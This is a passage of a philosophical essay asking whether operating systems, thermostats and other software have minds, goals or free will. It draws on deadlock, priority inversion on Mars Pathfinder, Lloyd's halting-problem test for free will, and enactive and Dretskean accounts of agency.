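A thermostat does slightly better. If someone opens a window, it keeps the heat on for longer, and the room may still reach the right temperature. But it has only one method, so it can't heat the room if the furnace breaks. Linux, like Romeo, can reach the same end by different paths, because it has several ways to free memory. But programmers wrote all of those paths in advance, and Linux can't invent another if they all fail.

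James's contrast is compatible with the claim that being stuck requires a norm. The deadlocked programs can be failing by their users' standard even if nothing in them aims to meet it.

Getting stuck counts against a system having a mind only if the system could have found and used a way round the obstacle. Romeo, locked in a cell with no way out, still wants Juliet. To apply James's test to an operating system, we therefore have to ask what it could have detected and what else it could have done.

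### Failing, detecting the failure and trying something else

McCarthy separated these abilities when he discussed the stuck valve that overheated the upstairs of his house. The thermostats had no false beliefs about the temperature, and the system had tried to turn off the hot water, but the valve stayed open.

The heating system was failing, but McCarthy saw no reason to say it knew this. It couldn't represent, report or take into account the fact that the valve hadn't closed. He imagined a more advanced system that would know whether its actions had succeeded, tell people when they hadn't, and adapt.

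The people in the house adapted by turning off all the heating until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. McCarthy remarked that the system was physically capable of doing this too but lacked "the knowledge or the will", and it failed James's test.

An operating system can detect some of its failures. When there is only one of each resource, it can draw an arrow from one resource to another whenever a process holds the first and is waiting for the second. If the first three conditions for deadlock hold, a circle of arrows means there is a deadlock. In the earlier example, one arrow goes from the photo to the catalogue and another goes back.

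When there are several identical resources, Coffman and colleagues check whether the processes could finish in some order. Suppose a computer has five tape drives. Process A holds two and needs one more, B holds two and needs three more, and one drive is free. A can take the free drive, finish and return all three, and then B can finish. If A needed two more drives instead of one, neither could finish, and they would be deadlocked.

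When the operating system finds a deadlock, it can end one of the processes so that the others can continue. Coffman and colleagues describe a method that assigns a penalty to taking away each resource and looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty. A system that used this method would detect its failure and try something else, but it would choose among options that its designers had listed.

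A watchdog timer detects failure much more crudely. It counts down, and working software has to restart the count at regular intervals. If the count reaches zero, the watchdog resets the computer. It doesn't detect what has gone wrong or whether the computer is achieving anything. Software stuck in an endless loop won't trigger a reset if the loop includes the instruction that restarts the count.

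NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft used a similar safeguard. It landed in July 1997, and within days its computer began resetting itself. A low-priority process that handled weather data sometimes held a lock that a high-priority process needed. Medium-priority processes then kept the processor busy, so the weather process couldn't run and release the lock. A separate check reset the computer when the high-priority process didn't finish on time.

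Engineers call this problem priority inversion, because a less important process in effect holds up a more important one. It was not a deadlock, because the processes weren't all waiting for one another in a circle. The weather process wasn't waiting for a lock and could have finished if it had got some processor time.

Resetting the computer got it working again but didn't remove the cause, so the resets recurred. Engineers reproduced the problem on a copy of the system on Earth. They sent the spacecraft a change that temporarily gave any process holding the lock the priority of the most important process waiting for it. The operating system already had this option, but it was switched off for that lock. As in McCarthy's house, people had to find a solution the machine was already capable of.

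### The digger wasp

An animal can also repeat an action that isn't working. A digger wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow and goes in to look around. She then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a short distance while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to look around again. In the well-known version of the story, she does this every time the experimenter moves the cricket.

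Philosophers and cognitive scientists have often used the wasp to show that behaviour can look intelligent and still be mechanical. *Sphexishness and Capability* discusses this kind of rut, called "sphexishness" after the wasp's scientific name, *Sphex*.

The evidence for the story is weaker than its fame suggests. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the observation to the French naturalist Henri Fabre in 1879 and credits Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter with making it widely known. Keijzer calls it a "questionable anecdote" and contrasts its clear message with the experimental results. Fabre himself reported that wasps in another colony stopped repeating the routine after two or three attempts and dragged the cricket straight in.

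Even if every wasp did repeat herself endlessly, this would show only that wasps are inflexible in one unusual situation. Someone who has lost her keys may also search the same coat pocket four times, and nobody concludes that she doesn't want them. The drivers of the four cars at the corners of the square all have minds, and they are as stuck as any pair of deadlocked processes. Unlike the processes, though, a driver can get out, see what is wrong and persuade somebody to reverse.

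A stuck system needs some way to interrupt what it is doing. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* describes a 1960s theory by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, that emotions serve this purpose. An agent has to commit to a plan to get anything done, but it also needs a way to break off when something unexpected happens. If a person is walking home thinking about dinner and a car speeds towards her, fear stops both the walking and the thinking so that she can get out of the way.

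The chapter takes the word "interrupt" from computing. Interrupts from the hardware timer keep the operating system from getting stuck when a process enters an endless loop, but they don't get the process out of the loop, which it continues the next time it runs.

### Why broken devices seem to have minds

Many people treat a computer as though it had a mind when it fails. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) cites a survey which found that when a computer doesn't do what they want, 79% of people scold it and 73% curse at it. Nicholas Epley, who co-wrote the paper, gives a similar example in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*: a driver thinks of a car as having a mind only when it won't start.

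Waytz and colleagues explain this by effectance motivation, the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. We know a lot about minds, so treating a puzzling device as if it had one helps us make sense of it. McCarthy and Dennett had suggested something similar, but Waytz and colleagues knew of no direct experimental test of it, so they ran six studies.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
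|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two groups of students, 49 and 63 | How often their computers had problems, and how far the computers seemed to have a mind, or beliefs and desires | Correlations of 0.52 for a mind and 0.34 for beliefs and desires |
| 2 | 32 people | Gadgets described as unpredictable or predictable | Ratings for having a mind of 2.02 and 1.69, on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| 3 | 23 people in a brain scanner | Much the same gadgets | 2.73 and 1.58, from 1 to 5 |
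| 4 | 55 museum visitors | A robot whose answers were evenly mixed, mostly yes or mostly no | 1.87, 1.57 and 1.26, from 1 to 5 |
| 5 | 63 people | Predicting a robot's actions for money, or just watching | 2.20 and 1.65, from 1 to 7 |
| 6 | 42 people | Treating things as if they had minds, or describing them objectively | Understanding and predictability scores of 0.13 and −0.13, where 0 is average |

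Only the first study was about real malfunctions, and it can't show what caused what. People who know little about computers, for example, might both have more problems with them and be more inclined to think they have minds.

The second study avoided this difficulty by describing the same gadgets in different ways. One was Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some participants read that they could program it either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed the snooze button. Others read that it would do one or the other, with no mention of programming. Participants gave the gadgets described as unpredictable higher ratings for having a mind, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, but rated them less attractive and less efficient. So they weren't simply giving higher ratings to gadgets they liked.

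These participants were told to answer literally, but they might still have been speaking figuratively, so the third study measured brain activity. When people judged whether the unpredictable gadgets had minds of their own, part of the medial prefrontal cortex that people use when thinking about other people's minds was more active. Waytz and colleagues took this as evidence that such judgements may be more than metaphor. However, they noted that the same region also responds to errors in prediction, which unpredictable gadgets might cause, and they based their interpretation partly on its links with other brain regions.

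In the fourth study, visitors asked a robot ten yes-or-no questions, and a computer chose the answers at random in fixed proportions. Visitors were most willing to ascribe a mind to the robot that said yes and no five times each, although the difference from the robot that mostly said yes was too small to be statistically reliable. In the fifth study, the robot's behaviour was the same for everyone, but some participants could earn a dollar for each correct prediction, and they ascribed more of a mind to it. This suggests that wanting to predict something can be enough to make people see more of a mind in it, even when its behaviour is no stranger.

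The effects were small in absolute terms. Except in the third study, average ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale even for the unpredictable devices, so most participants were far from saying that the devices definitely had minds.

The sixth study tested whether thinking of something as having a mind satisfies the desire to understand it. Participants watched videos of a dog, a robot, Clocky and moving shapes. They felt better able to understand and predict these things when they were told to treat them as having minds. The study didn't test whether their predictions were more accurate. A feeling of understanding is not enough to support McCarthy and Dennett's claim that mental descriptions actually help people predict and repair machines.

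Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, proposed that the desire for mastery directs attention to a thing's agency, and the desire for company to its experiences. This would fit how people talk about a frozen computer. They are more likely to accuse it of plotting against them than to ask whether it is in pain.

### Is agency just unpredictability?

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further than these experiments and suggests that, in many cases, agency is only an observer's failure to explain and predict what something does. A user whose program misbehaves may feel that a hostile intelligence is opposing him, while the programmer who wrote it sees a bug. Characters in a computer game seem less like agents as the player learns to predict them. On this view, there is no absolute difference between real and apparent agency,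 and a being that could predict us perfectly would see us as automatons.

An obvious objection is that nobody can predict how a tossed coin will land, yet nobody thinks it is an agent. The author answers that we know a coin behaves randomly, and knowing this is a useful prediction. Agency appears only when we don't know what to expect at all. Someone who kept failing to guess where a tornado would go next might feel that it was chasing them.

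A commenter replied that if a tornado really followed someone wherever he went, this would be evidence that something was steering it. The author then imagined that the person's own movements disturbed the air and changed the tornado's path. The tornado would then follow him without anything steering it, and he would be wrong to treat it as an agent. If he can be wrong about this, agency can't consist only in how things seem to him.

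Predictable things can also be agents. One person in the discussion, who had written a simulated robot that hunts for food, was willing to say that it had a limited kind of agency even though he knew exactly how it worked. Another pointed out that a game player whose moves are easy to predict may seem stupid but is still choosing them. Anyone who knows Romeo can likewise predict that he will get to Juliet, even without knowing whether he will climb the wall or walk round it.

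Unpredictability therefore explains why people ascribe agency better than it explains what agency is. Treating it as a mark of agency also conflicts with Dennett's account, in which treating something as an agent is justified when this makes its behaviour easier to predict. If the photo editor freezes, a user may call it stubborn, but this doesn't help him predict what it will do next. A programmer who finds the two locks can predict, without ascribing any stubbornness to the editor, that it will wait until something ends the backup program or makes that program release the photo. She also knows how to free the editor.

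## Decisions the operating system cannot predict, and free will

Whether a system can predict its own decisions may matter more than whether an observer can predict them. Seth Lloyd, a professor at MIT, argued in *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012) that people feel free because they can't know what they will decide until they have gone through the process of deciding. He thought this might also apply to an operating system, which he called "a decider *par excellence*".

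Lloyd illustrated the idea with his own lunches. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. A decision can therefore feel open to the person making it even when it is fixed in advance and obvious to someone else. Lloyd did not think randomness would make such decisions freer, because when someone decides by tossing a coin, the toss determines the choice.

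### The halting problem

Lloyd's argument starts from the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given program will run forever. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no general method can solve it.

To see why, suppose that someone has written a program called Predictor that always gives the right answer. A second programmer could use it to write another program, called Contrary, which works as follows:

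1. Contrary receives the code of some program.
2. It uses Predictor to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input.
3. If Predictor's answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

Now the programmer gives Contrary its own code as input. If Predictor predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops forever, and if Predictor predicts that Contrary will loop forever, Contrary stops. Predictor is wrong either way, so no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

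Lloyd applied this to "deciders", which take in the information they need for a decision, process it and output the result. Mathematically, a decider *d* receives a yes-or-no problem *k* and answers yes, answers no, or never answers. A program that could predict the outcome for every *d* and *k* would reveal when a decider would never answer, and so would solve the halting problem. Many decisions are still predictable, but there is no general way to tell in advance which ones.

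*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) makes a similar argument about agents. If an algorithm could predict every agent, someone could build an agent that used the algorithm to predict its own actions and then did the opposite.

### Deciders with a time limit

Real decisions usually have deadlines. Lloyd gives the example of a dog that will have to fight if it doesn't decide to flee in time. Suppose every decider has a limit of *T* steps, and failing to answer by then counts as a no. Anyone can then predict a decision by simulating the decider for *T* steps. Lloyd's second result is that no general method can always predict the decision within *T* steps.

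He proved this with a diagonal argument that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had used in 1965. Imagine a table with a row for every decider and a column for every problem, both numbered from 1. It might begin like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

The argument has four steps:

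1. Suppose some method can work out any entry in the table within *T* steps.
2. Build a new decider, *g*, that uses this method to find decider *k*'s answer to problem *k*, and then gives the opposite answer. In the example, *g* answers no, yes and no to the first three problems.
3. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so *g* also finishes within *T* steps and must have its own row in the table.
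4. When *g* reaches the problem with its own number, it has to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

So the supposed method doesn't exist, and any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider it is predicting.

Lloyd extended both results to deciders that can simulate any decider, including themselves. Such a decider can't answer every question about its own future decisions. He concluded that if it has a time limit, simulating its own decision takes longer than making it.

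That last conclusion goes beyond the proof, which shows only that a general method must *sometimes* take longer. Krumm and Müller (2021) point out in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that some programs have obvious inefficiencies that a simulation could skip. The theorems also don't establish how hard a particular decision is to predict. For any single yes-or-no decision, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will be right, although we may not know which.

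### Lloyd's four questions

Lloyd's test for free will consists of four questions that a decider asks itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by recursive reasoning, meaning any process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe it has free will. The fourth question also serves as a check, because Lloyd's theorems imply that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying.

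Lloyd counts a thermostat as a decider but says it fails the test. It seems to pass the second question as he words it, since a computer can easily simulate a thermostat. It fails the third because it has only two internal states and is too simple to model itself. The payroll program also fails the third, because it turns hours into wages without any model of how it does so.

The operating system does better. It clearly makes decisions, and Lloyd argues that it can simulate other computers if someone can add memory when it needs more. He also argues that it can refer to itself, because it has to allocate memory and processor time for its own work.

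| System | Is it a decider? | Could a computer simulate its reasoning? | Can it model itself? | Can it predict its decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Payroll program | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Operating system, according to Lloyd | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Lloyd imagines interviewing an operating system. It says that it is in charge, that it has twenty gigabytes of memory to allocate, and that it can't know its decisions until it has run its algorithms. It crashes when he asks whether it decides of its own free will. Lloyd concludes that the operating system "seems to possess all the criteria required for free will".

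This verdict is only about whether a decider believes itself free. Lloyd leaves open whether the belief is true. Compatibilists, who think free will can exist in a deterministic world, can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take them to explain an illusion, as *Some considerations on Determinism and Free Will* (2019) does. Lloyd also denies that passing the test implies consciousness. He admits that someone could wire a very simple device to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" to any four questions, and says we would not have to believe it. Because the test is meant for the decider's own use, cheating on it would deceive only the decider.

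But this is a problem for Lloyd's verdict, because no operating system has taken the test; he answered the questions on its behalf. He says programmers could make operating systems answer detailed questions about their own workings, but if the programmers only stored the four answers, the system would be no better than the wired device.

An operating system probably also does not believe it is free. McCarthy's conditions for ascribing beliefs favour the smallest set that explains the behaviour. We can explain everything a scheduler does by its records of processor time, without ascribing to it a belief that its next choice is still open.

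### Does an operating system model itself?

An operating system can allocate memory to itself with much less self-knowledge than the third question requires. It must track how much memory its code and records take up, but it can record this the same way it does for a web browser. Similarly, a payroll clerk who enters her own hours handles information about herself, but she doesn't need a model of how she makes decisions.

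Lloyd's other reason for answering yes for the operating system is that a computer with enough memory can run any program, including a simulation of itself. Programmers sometimes run a copy of an operating system inside a simulated computer. But most computers never do this, and when one does, its scheduler handles the simulation like any other process and doesn't use it to choose which process to run next.

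Lloyd could reply that the ability to simulate itself is enough, because a decider that never does so doesn't know its future decisions either. But the same is true of the thermostat. If the third question is to separate the operating system from the thermostat, having a self-model has to affect how a system decides. An operating system would better qualify for a yes if it tried out several schedules on a model of itself and then chose one.

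The assumption about memory also matters. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) notes that it is always possible to determine whether a machine with limited memory will stop, because it has only finitely many states. For instance, a device with 10 bits of memory has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If it is still running after 1,024 steps without outside input, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever.

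A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 69 billion possible states. That is far too many for anyone to check, but the number is finite, so the phone is, strictly speaking, a finite automaton. Lloyd says the thermostat fails his test partly because it is a finite automaton.

This objection has two good replies. Azadi lets an agent use its surroundings as extra memory, much as a person uses paper, and a phone can store data on other computers. Lloyd's second theorem also avoids most of the problem, because a decider that stops after *T* steps can use only limited memory. He included it partly because he accepted that the halting problem might not apply directly to real decisions.

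### How predictable is a scheduler?

A general theorem about deciders may be of little use for understanding one that follows a simple rule. In the earlier example of Linux's older scheduler, a video player and a file compressor took equal turns, starting with the compressor. If neither process has to wait and no others start, they will keep alternating, and the player will get every even-numbered turn. The scheduler needs a million comparisons to reach the millionth turn, but we can predict that the player will get it because a million is even.

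In practice, the pattern breaks when someone clicks on an icon or the player has to wait for the disk. The scheduler can't predict these events because it lacks information about the outside world, not because it is difficult to simulate oneself. A thermostat can't predict when someone will open a window for the same reason.

The best reply on Lloyd's behalf is that an operating system has to run whatever programs its users give it. Suppose a program searches for a number with some unusual property and requests disk access only if it finds one. To predict whether it will have to handle that request, the operating system must predict whether the search will succeed. A method that could predict all such decisions would have to predict what every possible program will do, which the halting problem rules out if memory is unlimited. This argument doesn't apply to the thermostat or the payroll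 program, because users can't give them arbitrary programs to run.

A program could even deliberately make the operating system's predictions wrong. If the operating system published a forecast that the program would be running at noon, the program could read the forecast and go to sleep just before noon. The program wouldn't need to be conscious to do this. *Ten Testable Properties of Consciousness* describes a non-conscious automaton that takes a prediction of its own behaviour as an input. The operating system could avoid the problem by keeping its forecast secret. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes more generally that a predictor that shares its predictions can control what an agent does by choosing what to tell it.

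This reply rests on a real difference between an operating system and the two simpler systems. But on this account the difficulty of prediction comes mostly from the programs, whereas Lloyd wanted to explain how a decider's own reasoning makes its decisions feel open. A bus driver can't predict every stop he will make, because he doesn't know where passengers will want to get off, but this isn't what makes him feel free.

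### Prediction and actual freedom

Even if a system can't predict itself, something else may be able to. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that arguments like Lloyd's don't rule out one agent, Alice, predicting another, Bob, and that she needs only slightly more computing power than he has. He notes that a program taking *n*^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes *n*² steps. If *n* is 1,000, that is about 1,000,691 steps instead of 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors.

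Alice may have to hide her prediction from Bob so he doesn't defy it, but she can seal it in an envelope and show him afterwards. Aaronson thinks being predicted by Alice would threaten Bob's free will more than being able to predict himself would. An engineer with a faster computer, the operating system's code and a record of all its inputs would be in Alice's position.

Lloyd had allowed for this, writing that a decision remains open to the person making it even if a neuroscientist has already predicted it from that person's brain signals. This is a fair answer if the aim is to explain why people feel free, but it doesn't show that they are free.

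Krumm and Müller argue that the speed of prediction has no bearing on actual freedom. They imagine a cook, John, who makes an omelette with maple syrup one morning because he remembers his late Canadian wife. The night before, scientists scanned his apartment and his brain, and a computer locked in a safe simulates both and correctly predicts the omelette. Any doubt this raises about John's freedom is the same whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast.

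Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether the simulation had to reproduce John's thoughts about his wife. If every successful prediction has to contain a copy of the process that led to his choice, John is in a sense the source of that choice. They call this computational sourcehood. They conjecture that most programs have it, but have not proved this or settled on an exact definition. The scheduler with two steadily running processes seems to lack it, because we can predict its choices from odd and even numbers without tracking either process's total.

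Some definitions of free will don't depend on self-prediction. In *Can A Robot Have Free Will?*, Farnsworth (2017) requires a self that determines the choice and more than one option that could really happen. An ordinary scheduler fails the second requirement, because the same records always lead to the same choice.

The philosopher Christian List argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) that free will requires neither chance nor unpredictability. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, yet the choice is still his. He holds that a system has free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires, chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. He denies that thermostats and chess computers have free will, because we can explain them at least as simply without mentioning choice. The same is true of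 a scheduler that picks the process with the lowest total. A whole operating system is harder to explain that way, but List would count it as free only if treating it as an agent explained its behaviour better than describing its mechanisms.

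## Whether the goals belong to the software or to its makers

People chose an operating system's scheduling weights, its low-memory thresholds and the rules that apply them. Searle held that tools serve our purposes. On that view, kswapd, the Linux process that frees memory, has a goal only in the sense that a corkscrew does. Franklin and Graesser allow an agent's "own" agenda to come from a designer, but other writers think a designer's agenda can never be the system's own.

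That is easy to accept for a corkscrew. It is harder to accept for software that keeps itself working. Suppose a Linux computer does three things without a user's request:

- When a background service such as the print daemon crashes, a program called the service manager starts it again.
- After a power cut, the file system (the part of the operating system that records where everything is on the disk) reads a journal of the changes it was making, and completes or discards each one.
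- Every night, the computer downloads new versions of its own programs, checks the developers' digital signatures and installs them.

A bacterium also repairs and maintains itself, and many writers who deny that software has its own goals call the bacterium an agent. They have to explain how it differs from software.

### Individuality, action and norms

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires an agent to be an individual, to be the source of its actions, and to act by norms that arise from the agent itself.

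To be an individual, a system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this problem because it makes its own membrane. But the argument shows only that some agents must draw their own boundaries.

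Barandiaran and colleagues considered two ways to define the source of an action and found problems with both. It can't always be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird uses the wind. It can't simply be whatever statistically drives the interaction, because a person who dives off a cliff moves much like one who falls off it, except for a split second at the start. They settled on a weaker idea, which they express in three equations:

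dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. The first two equations treat them alike, since the change in each depends on both. Q stands for the conditions that govern this exchange, and p for the conditions the system can alter. In the third equation, the system's own state changes p over some period T. The diver's muscles, for example, take her from standing on rock to falling through air.

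The requirement about norms is that an agent must be able to fail by its own standard, not just in an observer's opinion. A planet doesn't meet this requirement because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The requirement also excludes the tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease, because she is the source of the movements but they don't serve any goal of hers.

| System | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the activity? | Does the activity meet a norm of its own? |
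|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell |
| Person with a tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Barandiaran and colleagues then describe the kind of system that meets all three conditions, which are also the starting point of *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025). Such a system is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The network adjusts its exchanges with the environment in ways that help keep some of its processes going, and its norms come from what it needs to continue. Living things meet this definition, but Barandiaran and colleagues think habits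 or patterns of brain activity might also form such networks.

### How far an operating system meets the conditions

An operating system goes surprisingly far toward meeting the criterion that a system's parts depend on one another. The service manager can't run unless the scheduler gives it processor time, and on most Linux computers the whole system halts if the service manager ends. The print daemon depends on both, but neither depends on it, so by this criterion it is part of the system's surroundings.

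The operating system also changes the conditions of its exchanges with other programs. When it sets the hardware timer, it determines when it will get the processor back. It can also end a program, which an ordinary program can't normally do to it.

The main difficulty is that most of the norms for an operating system have nothing to do with its own continuation. A scheduler that starved the file compressor of processor time for years would fail its users, but it would keep running. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system should not count as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms from outside, such as a function someone else gave it to optimise.

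The kswapd daemon is a better candidate for having goals of its own, because a computer that runs out of memory may stop responding. The standard that people chose matches something the system needs. But if an administrator set the threshold to a harmful value, kswapd would still work towards it, and ordinarily nothing in the operating system would correct it. In a bacterium, by contrast, metabolism influences swimming, and swimming brings in the food that metabolism needs.

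The thermostat and the payroll program do worse. A thermostat works equally well whether someone sets it to 15 degrees or 20, and neither temperature helps keep the thermostat in existence. The payroll program's calculations don't maintain the program at all.

The computer's three kinds of self-maintenance also depend on standards and parts that other people made. The service manager restarts the print daemon by loading the same program from the disk. The file system restores its records to a condition that programmers have defined as consistent. An update resembles Barandiaran and colleagues' example of a doctor operating on a patient, in which the patient benefits but the doctor does the work, although the computer initiates the update itself.

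### Self-production

A cell makes its own parts. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes it as three linked processes. Metabolism produces proteins, fats and other large molecules. The cell's regulated interior allows the proteins to fold into working shapes. Some of those proteins sit in the membrane and control what passes through it, which keeps the interior regulated. Each process makes the others possible, so if one stops for long, they all stop.

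Jaeger argues that this gives every organism a goal that nobody assigned to it, which is to stay alive. An organism must keep rebuilding itself or it will fall apart. An algorithm doesn't have to do anything to persist, since someone can store, erase and reload it indefinitely without affecting its performance. Its goals therefore have to come from a programmer or a user, even when people specify them only indirectly, as in machine learning.

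This contrast is clearer for a program than for a running process. The file on the disk persists without effort, but the running system disappears when the power fails. Laptops try to avoid this by dimming the screen and saving the contents of memory when the battery runs low. Surviving a pause doesn't rule out self-production either, since fertility clinics freeze embryos and thaw them years later. The remaining difference is that a thawed embryo must resume making itself, while a restarted operating system only has to run.

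According to Jaeger, engineers separate software from hardware as cleanly as possible so that the same machine can do as many different jobs as possible. A program with a stake in its own survival would be a nuisance on such a machine. An operating system that updates itself will install any version with the right signature, even one that removes half of its functions. If it refused, its owner would suspect a fault or a virus. A cell has no such separation between software and hardware, because the molecules that read its genes are themselves products of those genes.

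Some operating systems come closer to self-production because they include the tools to turn their own source code into a new working copy of the whole system, including those tools. But programmers wrote the source code, and the hardware stays the same. The system also works equally well if it never makes the copy, whereas a cell dies if it stops making proteins.

Jaeger requires more than Barandiaran and colleagues. He thinks software would have to generate its own hardware, to suit its own goals, before it could be an agent. He accepts that a program can simulate self-production, but doubts that the simulation would be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues require only a network that sustains itself and acts to protect itself, whatever it consists of. By their definition, an operating system doesn't qualify as an agent because of how people now build it, but a different kind of software might.

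### Dretske on meaning and learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought goals become a system's own through learning. He distinguished two kinds of cause, which *The Nature of Consciousness* illustrates with a thermostat. The triggering cause is a drop in temperature, which explains why the thermostat turns on the furnace now. The structuring cause is how somebody designed the thermostat, which explains why a drop in temperature has this effect at all.

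Dretske was trying to answer a worry about meaning. In a passage that *It Is What You Think* quotes, he describes the common view that even if an event in the brain means something, its meaning doesn't help to explain what it does. His answer was that meaning can explain behaviour by being part of the structuring cause. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the conditions for this:

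1. An internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. A state of its visual system comes to cause pecking because it correlates with red pellets. The bird now eats the pellets because of what that state means.

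The service manager fails this test. Its record that the print daemon has stopped is accurate and leads to a restart, but the service manager didn't learn to respond this way. A programmer linked the record to the restart because she knew what the record would mean, so its meaning explains what she did. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer, 2007) quotes Dretske's requirement for agency that "the thinking must explain the doing", and here the programmer did the thinking. The same is true of the thermostat, the payroll program and the ordinary scheduler.

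Software that learns can meet all three conditions. Suppose the self-tuning scheduler also counts the programs waiting for the disk and finds by trial that long turns work better when the count is high. It then uses long turns at those times because a high count is a sign of a busy disk.

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, learned to label photographs of pandas because a pattern inside it was correlated with pandas. It meets the conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin therefore also requires the learning to be sensitive to how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, so that the system can learn to do one thing in order to make another possible.

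The original self-tuning scheduler doesn't meet this further condition. In its morning trials, it faces what researchers call a bandit problem, like a gambler comparing two slot machines. Butlin says systems for solving such problems are not generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. A memory manager would come closer to meeting the condition if it learned to clear space in the morning because this let it start a large program in the afternoon.

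Butlin's main example of a system that passes is a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. Its engineers decided that it would try to maximise the score. Butlin still counts it as an agent with goals, because it learned for itself which actions lead to a high score. Barandiaran and colleagues would object that the score is a norm from outside the program.

### Organisms didn't choose their goals either

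If a goal has to originate in the system that pursues it, animals may not have goals of their own either. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) asks the reader to imagine wanting to see the 25th century. You have yourself frozen until 2401, inside a robot that will find energy and avoid danger for over 400 years. Because you can't foresee everything, you build it to make its own plans. It may form alliances with other robots, and one of them may even persuade it to abandon you. Dennett argues that anyone who says the robot's goals are merely derived from yours must say something similar about people, because natural selection built our bodies as machines for preserving genes.

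Dretske replied to Dennett that an artefact such as this robot could acquire meanings of its own by learning, but could not be created with them. Dennett thought this gave learning too much importance, because if trial and error during one animal's life can give its states meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same for instincts. He also endorsed an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked what marks the moment when training ends and the state's meaning becomes fixed. The self-tuning scheduler runs new trials every morning, so it has no obvious moment when this happens.

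The comparison with evolution is a weaker objection to Barandiaran and colleagues' account. They accept that evolution and other agents may have helped to make an agent what it is, but their requirement concerns how the system works now and whether its norms come from what it needs to keep existing. A bacterium that engineers assembled molecule by molecule would meet this requirement, so being made by engineers isn't what disqualifies an operating system.

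Theories that base an organism's goals on its survival must explain why continuing to exist should count as success. Bauer, who defends the reality of norms in nature, quotes William James's argument that, in purely physical terms, it doesn't. James wrote that an animal's organs are indifferent to its survival, and that survival becomes a standard only when some intelligence, possibly the animal's own, treats it as one. If that is right, a bacterium's goals depend on an onlooker as much as a thermostat's do. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, also ask whether the agency of bacteria and plants is real or a useful fiction. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds an ambiguity in how enactive theory defines value and norms.

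Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that a bacterium ceases to exist if it stops maintaining itself, regardless of who is watching, whereas a thermostat that fails to keep a room warm still exists. This difference is real, but it doesn't fully answer James, because the fact that the bacterium will cease to exist doesn't show that it ought to continue.

### Employees and stored targets

People often work towards goals that others have set. A payroll clerk follows her employer's rules and, like a payroll program, did not choose the pay rates. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an individual internalises norms from society, acts on them, and succeeds or fails in a way that affects her. If the clerk pays everyone late, she may lose her job or think less of herself. She can also weigh her employer's goals against her other goals, and resign.

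The payroll program has nothing to weigh the employer's goals against. A rival product may replace an operating system that keeps crashing, but the operating system doesn't act to prevent this. So the reply shows that a goal from outside can become one's own, though this seems to require that somebody already exists to adopt it.

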